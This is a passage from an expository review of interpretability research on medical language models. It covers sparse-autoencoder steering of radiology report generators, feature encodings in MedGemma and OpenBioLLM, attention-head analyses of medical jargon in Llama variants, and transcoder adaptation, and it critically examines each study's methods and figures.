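Bouzid and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, whereas Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, edited many at once to reduce errors in reports. They studied RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, and on each model they trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, 64 of them active per token.

To choose features, they found about 500 per layer whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then set each one to zero while the model wrote 100 reports. They listed the feature for suppression if errors fell and for boosting if errors rose. When generating the final reports, they set the suppressed features to zero, doubled the boosted ones, and added only the resulting difference to the model's activations.

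Their main measure was GREEN, which uses a language model to compare each report with the radiologist's:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + errors)

They also combined GREEN with three other automatic measures into a composite score. They chose all settings on validation data and evaluated on the test set once.

| | RadVLM | LLaVA-Rad | CheXOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN, before | 27.7 | 28.5 | 22.3 |
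| GREEN, after | 28.8 | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| Composite gain, as reported | 5.4% | 7.2% | 17.0% |
| Composite gain, recalculated | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.7% |

The GREEN gains were statistically significant in all three models. The last row applies the paper's weights to its published component scores, and the result doesn't support the 17 per cent figure for CheXOne.

For RadVLM, the reports on the MIMIC-CXR test set contained more errors after steering:

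| Errors in RadVLM's reports | MIMIC-CXR, before | After | IU-Xray, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

A report's GREEN score can rise even when its errors increase, because recovering a missing finding both adds a match and removes an error. Suppose a report has two matched findings, two missing ones and two false ones, for a score of 2/6, or 0.33. If steering recovers one missing finding but adds two false ones, errors increase from four to five, yet the score rises to 3/8, or 0.38.

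Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the gain is real because other measures improved too. But they note in their appendix that two of those measures also favour recovering findings over avoiding false ones, so their improvement is weaker evidence. They attribute the additional false findings mainly to more complete reports, with some repetition of stock phrases. In at least one case, though, steering added an effusion and atelectasis to an accurate report of a normal study.

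The same features and settings gave better results on IU-Xray, a dataset from Indiana University, where total errors fell by 713, although false findings still increased. The method may therefore suit a hospital that worries more about missed findings than false alarms, but it did not make RadVLM invent fewer findings.

The choice of features is also uncertain. At layer 24, setting a feature to zero increased false findings for 494 of the 500 features tested. It seems unlikely that almost every feature prevents false findings. All 500 tests used the same 100 unedited reports for comparison, so if those reports happened to contain unusually few false findings, almost any change would appear to add some. Repeating the tests on another 100 reports would show which effects persist.

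Feature 15810 shows the same problem. Its strongest examples come from reports that repeat "There is a prosthetic aortic valve" over and over. Setting it to zero added 30 false findings per 100 reports, yet it was clearly active in only 43 of 9,951 reports. The 30 errors could have come from a single report that kept repeating the same false finding.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared different strengths, numbers of features and layers, and also tested only boosting or only suppressing features. These comparisons help show which settings work, but they all use the selected features. Doubling and suppressing the same numbers of random features would show how much the selection matters.

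Features to boost had similar effects on the four types of error in every pair of models (cosine similarity 0.91 to 0.95), while the effects of features to suppress were less alike (as low as 0.25). Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that the models report well in similar ways but make errors in different ways. However, similar effects don't show that the models encode the same concepts, because two features can both prevent missed findings while one responds to rib fractures and the other to pacemakers.

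## Medical models compared with each other and with general models

Two medical models can have similar exam scores and still encode their input differently. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) argue that this affects how safely hospitals can use them. In a preprint, they compared OpenAI's GPT-5, the text-only version of MedGemma-27B, and OpenBioLLM-70B on cancer staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread and largely determines its treatment. They altered physician-validated oncology cases in 355 systematic ways.

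Changing only the prompt format shifted staging accuracy by more than 50 per cent, which could mean percentage points or a relative change. The models also gave definite stages for cases that lacked the necessary information. For example, tumour size alone isn't enough to fully stage a breast cancer, because the stage also depends on whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes or other organs.

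Changing the format can greatly affect a model's performance even when it has the relevant medical knowledge. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested Gemma models on triage, the smaller one did much better after the researchers changed which letter stood for which answer.

GPT-5's activations are not public, so Modi and colleagues trained SAEs only for the two open models. They used a billion tokens from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes, about 20 times as many tokens as O'Neill and colleagues used for their medical dictionaries. That is 20,000 tokens per note, several times the length of a typical discharge summary, so the SAEs were probably trained on the same notes repeatedly.

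### Strong features for words, weak features for context

Modi and colleagues found that strongly active features in MedGemma encoded which word a token was, while weakly active ones encoded what it meant in context. They call this hierarchical encoding. In OpenBioLLM, they found that the information was spread evenly instead.

Suppose a note describes a mass in the left breast. The word "mass" could also come from "body mass index", so the model needs context to interpret it. Two models might represent the token with these feature strengths:

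| Feature | Hierarchical | Even |
|---|---|---|
| The word "mass" | 10 | 5.9 |
| Tumour | 2 | 5.9 |
| Left breast | 1 | 5.9 |

If the three directions are perpendicular, both activations have the same length, and a probe could read all three features from either. But an SAE that kept only the strongest feature and missed the other two would recover 95 per cent of the squared length in the hierarchical model and a third in the even model. High explained variance would therefore be especially misleading for the hierarchical model.

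The hierarchical pattern may be common outside medicine. In the test by Minegishi and colleagues, the strongest feature in all three public dictionaries was usually the same for two meanings of a word, as expected if that feature represents the word itself. None of the underlying models had special medical training, so OpenBioLLM may be unusual.

If MedGemma encodes context in its weak features, very sparse dictionaries are a poor tool for studying it. The dictionaries Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz used to study misleading hints may have dropped some of the weak features that distinguished a question with a hint from one without.

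The choice of SAE can also exaggerate the hierarchy. An L1 penalty reduces every feature's strength by a similar amount. Subtracting 0.8 from the hierarchical example leaves 9.2, 1.2 and 0.2, so the word loses 8 per cent of its strength and "left breast" loses 80 per cent. Layer depth also affects the comparison, because activations in the first layers contain little context. A fair comparison needs dictionaries of the same design and similar sparsity, trained at several depths in each model.

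A weak feature can still have a large influence, because a later layer may multiply it by a large weight. Ablating a weak "tumour" feature could then change the predicted stage more than ablating a strong "mass" feature. Researchers could test this by ablating each feature separately and measuring the change in staging accuracy.

### Why retrieved text might help one model and harm another

Developers often try to make a medical model more accurate by retrieving relevant passages, such as staging guidelines, and adding them to the prompt. Modi and colleagues report that a model's encodings affected how it responded to the retrieved passages, and warn that a method that helps one architecture may harm another.

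The "mass" example shows how this could happen. Attention copies information from the retrieved passage into the patient's tokens, which changes their features. If a relevant passage on breast tumours adds 2 to the tumour feature, the feature doubles from 2 to 4 in the hierarchical model but rises by only a third, from 5.9 to 7.9, in the even model. If an irrelevant passage, perhaps about body mass index, instead subtracts 2, the hierarchical model loses the tumour information completely, while the even model keeps two-thirds of it.

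So a hierarchical encoding could make a model more sensitive to retrieval, which could help or hurt depending on the passage. The example also assumes that both models change their features by the same amount, which needn't be true. One model might be better at ignoring irrelevant text or at handling long prompts.

A direct test would add the same passage to a case, then restore the weak features to the strengths they had without the passage. If this removed most of retrieval's effect in MedGemma but not in OpenBioLLM, the encoding would be a good explanation for any difference in how the two models respond to retrieval. Without such a test, that difference could have many explanations.

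### Why two models can't separate the causes

MedGemma and OpenBioLLM differ in almost every way that could affect an encoding.

| | MedGemma-27B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 70 billion |
| Parent model | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 |
| Layers | 62 | 80 |
| Neurons per activation | 5,376 | 8,192 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | About 262,000 | About 128,000 |
| Medical training | Google's data and methods | Saama AI Labs' data and methods |
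| Dictionary | Trained on MedGemma | Trained on OpenBioLLM |

Several of these differences could plausibly explain the pattern that Modi and colleagues found. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers can attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, so information from the start of a long hospital note has fewer ways to reach a token near the end, which could weaken contextual features. Llama 3 has no such limit within its context window. OpenBioLLM also has wider activations, which leave more room for separate directions, and training on Saama's medical data may have encouraged the use of context more than training on Google's did.

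These explanations all predict the same result for these two models. With only one model of each kind, no statistical method can separate the effects of size, parent model, medical data and dictionary. Testing more cancer cases or notes would measure the difference between the two models more precisely but wouldn't reveal its cause.

The term "architecture" is therefore too narrow for what Modi and colleagues compared. Their practical advice still applies: if two models respond differently to retrieval, for whatever reason, a hospital should test each one before using it.

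### What medical training changes in Gemma

Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from removes most of these differences. Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3 (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*). In their layer maps, Marinescu and colleagues found that the two models group symptoms, diseases and drugs in almost the same way.

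A dictionary trained on a general Gemma model also fits MedGemma well. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how rephrasing a question changes the answers of medical models that read images, applied such a dictionary, with about 16,000 features, to layer 17 of MedGemma-4B. It left 0.54 per cent of the variance unexplained, with about 77 features active per token. The paper describes both the dictionary and MedGemma's parent as Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 activations have a different number of dimensions from MedGemma-4B's, so the dictionary presumably came from Gemma 3.

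This is some evidence against Vaidyanathan and colleagues' suggestion that chapter steering failed in MedGemma-4B because its borrowed dictionary no longer fitted. But the dictionary could still miss a small medical change. A change equal to 7 per cent of an activation's length makes up only about 0.5 per cent of its squared length, which is small enough to fall within the part the dictionary leaves unexplained.

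Medical training changed MedGemma's behaviour. Three physicians rated each answer to a set of open-ended medical questions, and they judged 15.4 per cent of MedGemma-4B's answers inaccurate, compared with 18.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Sellergren and colleagues also report gains of 15.5 to 18.1 per cent in classifying findings on chest X-rays. These improvements must come from changes in the model, even if UMAP and explained variance barely show them.

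### Medical jargon in two versions of Llama

Keng and Sun looked for such changes in a model's attention heads and MLPs in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version with the same architecture and size but further medical training.

The two tasks used terms and sentences from hospital notes. In the understanding task, the model chose a term's definition from five options. The wrong options defined related terms, so for "aorta" they included descriptions of other large blood vessels. In the identification task, the model decided whether a layperson would be unlikely to understand a term.

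| | Instruct | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, accuracy | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Identification, accuracy | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The general model scored higher on both tasks, but the gap on the understanding task was small and the two models' confidence intervals overlapped. That gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the opening instruction to act as a clinical assistant.

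The gap in identification is larger, but the labels are doubtful. All the terms came from hospital notes, where experts had marked them as difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then relabelled a term as non-jargon if its medical definition resembled an everyday definition in Wiktionary. So the experts had marked even the non-jargon terms as difficult. Some of these, such as "tablet", are clearly familiar words, but UltraMedical may have lost points for agreeing with the experts.

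UltraMedical and Instruct disagreed about whether 565 terms were jargon. Only UltraMedical labeled the term jargon in 563 of these cases, so the medical model seems to apply the label more freely. It was right in 196 of the 563. An AUC would show whether it is also worse at ranking terms by difficulty, because AUC doesn't depend on a model's threshold for calling a term jargon.

### Which components contain the difference

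To find the source of the difference, Keng and Sun split each answer's score among the model's 1,056 components (1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs). The split is possible because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the final score is a sum over these outputs:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₅₆s₁₀₅₆

Here sⱼ is component j's direct contribution to the score of an answer letter, and each weight wⱼ is normally 1. Suppose three components contribute 2, −0.5 and −0.3 to the "jargon" score minus the "not jargon" score. The total is 1.2, so the model answers "jargon", even though two of the three contributions count towards "not jargon". Keng and Sun measured how accurate the model's answers would be if each component alone determined them.

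On the understanding task, the two models had four of their top five components in common: three attention heads, in layers 17, 26 and 31, and the MLP in layer 29. In Instruct, the best single head reached 75.5 per cent, almost as high as the whole model. The rankings of all components were also similar, with a correlation of 0.72 on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list (1 would mean identical rankings). On the identification task, the correlation was 0.59, and the top-five lists had no component in common.

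Ablation gives stronger evidence that the two models use the same components to understand jargon. Removing the top 20 components reduced both models to guessing, while removing random components did much less damage. Removing the other model's top components had almost the same effect on each model as removing its own. Removing only the head in layer 17 lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in Instruct and 7.3 in UltraMedical, while removing any other single top component lowered it by at most 0.7 points.

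Keng and Sun conclude that medical training changed how much certain components contribute without reorganising where the knowledge is. Their evidence supports this well for the understanding task at the level of heads and MLPs, but the experiment can't show whether training rearranged the neurons or features inside a component. It also has no baseline for the correlation of 0.72. A copy of Llama trained further on legal text might match Instruct just as closely.

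They also conclude that identification depends on many components, because removing the top 20 reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. But the models had little accuracy to lose. Instruct scored only 8.8 points above guessing and UltraMedical only 3.1, compared with more than 50 points on the understanding task. This result is therefore weak evidence that the ability is distributed across many components.

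### A bias that may belong to the answer format

Next, Keng and Sun learned new weights for the components from 1,200 training examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. UltraMedical's accuracy on identification rose from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent, while Instruct's fell from 58.8 to 57.8.

The new weights almost eliminated two of UltraMedical's components, a head in layer 30 and the MLP in layer 29. In Instruct, the same components kept weights of 0.39 and 0.27. Both favoured the answer "jargon", and Keng and Sun conclude that medical training had amplified this tendency. They report that the new weights corrected 270 false positives and introduced 146 false negatives. The net gain would be 124 answers, but a rise of 3.0 points is only about 90, so other answers must also have become wrong.

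Both components are close to the output and also scored well on the definition task, so they may help to select an answer letter in any multiple-choice question. In the identification task, "yes, this is jargon" was always option A, so the results cannot distinguish a component that favours A from one that favours jargon.

Keng and Sun tested a version with the two options reversed, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in both models. The models could still prefer A. Half the terms are jargon, so a model that chose A too often would make more false positives in one order and more false negatives in the other, with similar accuracy in both. Comparing the types of error in the two orders would show whether the models have this preference.

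Some components respond to technical language beyond medicine. Keng and Sun repeated the identification task with terms from materials science and compared the results with ordinary yes-or-no reading questions. In Instruct, nine components ranked in the top 50 for both kinds of jargon but not for the reading questions, compared with about two expected if the rankings were unrelated. One head in layer 20 was 76.9 per cent accurate on materials science, compared with 73.9 per cent for the full model. General training had therefore already produced components that help to recognise technical terms, although "medical jargon" head would be too narrow a name for one of them.

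UltraMedical is only one medical model. Its developers chose both its data and its training method, and either could have produced the differences. Keng and Sun tried to train their own version under controlled conditions, but the result was not reliable enough to use.

### Following medical reasoning with transcoders

In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) controlled the training more closely. They trained only the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B on medical data, keeping its attention weights fixed. They then used transcoders to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

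A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input:

MLP(x) ≈ D ReLU(Ex + b) + b′

E and D have the same roles as in an SAE. But a transcoder approximates the MLP's calculation, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and follow how features in one layer activate features in the next.

Suppose an early feature for a heart murmur has a strength of 2, and the direction it adds has a dot product of 0.5 with the row that detects an infected heart valve in a later transcoder. Its direct contribution to the later feature is 2 × 0.5, or 1. If a feature for fever contributes another 1, and the later feature becomes active only when its total input reaches 1.5, then murmur and fever activate it together but not alone. An attribution graph shows many such contributions as arrows between features. Tan and colleagues made their graphs readable by removing minor features and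 merging related ones.

Researchers found two mechanisms operating in parallel. In pattern matching, features for the symptoms contribute directly to the diagnosis. In multi-hop reasoning, those features first activate an intermediate concept. For example, a model might go directly from "fever" and "murmur" to "order blood cultures" because the words often appear together, or it might first activate the feature for an infected heart valve.

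Both routes can give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Removing the infected-valve feature would help distinguish them. If the model still recommended blood cultures, the direct route must have been enough.

Tan and colleagues report that medical training strengthened correct reasoning patterns. This finding describes the structure of the graphs, which can change depending on which features researchers remove or merge. Researchers could measure the effect of training across many questions by counting how often the correct intermediate diagnosis appears before and after training, and how often removing that diagnosis changes the answer.

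Training new transcoders for every medical model would take a lot of compute. Tan and colleagues instead took existing transcoders for Gemma and trained them a little further on the same medical data, which they found more than 1,000 times as efficient as starting from scratch. The adapted transcoders are also easier to compare with the originals. They start with the same features, so researchers can follow feature 500 from one version to the other, whereas two transcoders trained separately can differ because of their random seeds.

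The shared starting point could make the models look more alike than they are, because brief training may keep an old feature where a new one would fit better. It could also create a false difference if only the medical model's transcoders are adapted to medical text. The medical graphs may then be clearer only because their dictionary suits the questions better. Adapting the general model's transcoders to the same text would remove this problem.

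Fixing the attention weights also limits the result. Any change in the model must begin in the MLPs, which makes the change easier to trace. But when all the weights are trained, a model may learn medicine partly by changing which tokens attention reads from. The experiment therefore shows one way medical training can alter Gemma, and MedGemma may have changed in other ways.

### Comparisons that would isolate each cause

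The simplest next step would be to run Modi and colleagues' analysis on the general models from which MedGemma and OpenBioLLM were trained. If Gemma 3 27B already had strong features for words and weak ones for context, MedGemma's medical training could not have created that pattern. If Llama 3 70B had the same pattern, medical training would probably be why OpenBioLLM's encoding is more even. Both general models are open, so this would require new dictionaries but no language model training.

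To separate the parent from the medical data, researchers would need to give each parent both kinds of medical training:

| | Google's medical training | Saama's medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma | New model A |
| Llama 3 70B | New model B | OpenBioLLM |

Suppose the strongest feature accounts for 95 per cent of an activation's squared length in MedGemma and 33 per cent in OpenBioLLM, as in the "mass" example. If the figure were 95 per cent in model A (Gemma with Saama's training) and 33 per cent in model B (Llama with MedGemma's training), the parent model would explain the difference. If the figures were reversed, the medical training would explain it. If both were 95 per cent, the cause would be the combination of Llama and Saama's training, because only OpenBioLLM would spread the activation more evenly across features.

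Even this design would not isolate architecture, because Gemma and Llama also differ in size and in the general text they were trained on. To isolate it, researchers would have to train two designs from scratch with the same text, tokenizer and number of parameters. They would also need to train each design several times with different random seeds, to measure how much models differ by chance alone. This would take a great deal of computing at 27 billion parameters and far less for a small patient-record model like FlatASCEND, though results from the small model might not apply to large models that process prose.

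The effect of training data is easier to isolate. Researchers could train one copy of a model on medical text and another on the same amount of legal text, using identical methods. The legal copy would show which changes come from further training of any kind. Training a single SAE on activations from all the copies would provide a common set of features for comparing them. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would show which differences are reliable.

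Comparing MedGemma 2 with the original MedGemma won't isolate the effect of the new training data, because the parent model and the data have again changed together. According to Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2*, the new version starts from Gemma 4 and has broader clinical training data. Its larger model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion at a time, because it sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Comparing it with the general Gemma 4 model of the same design would be more informative. Researchers could then test whether medical training changes the experts themselves or which experts process medical tokens.
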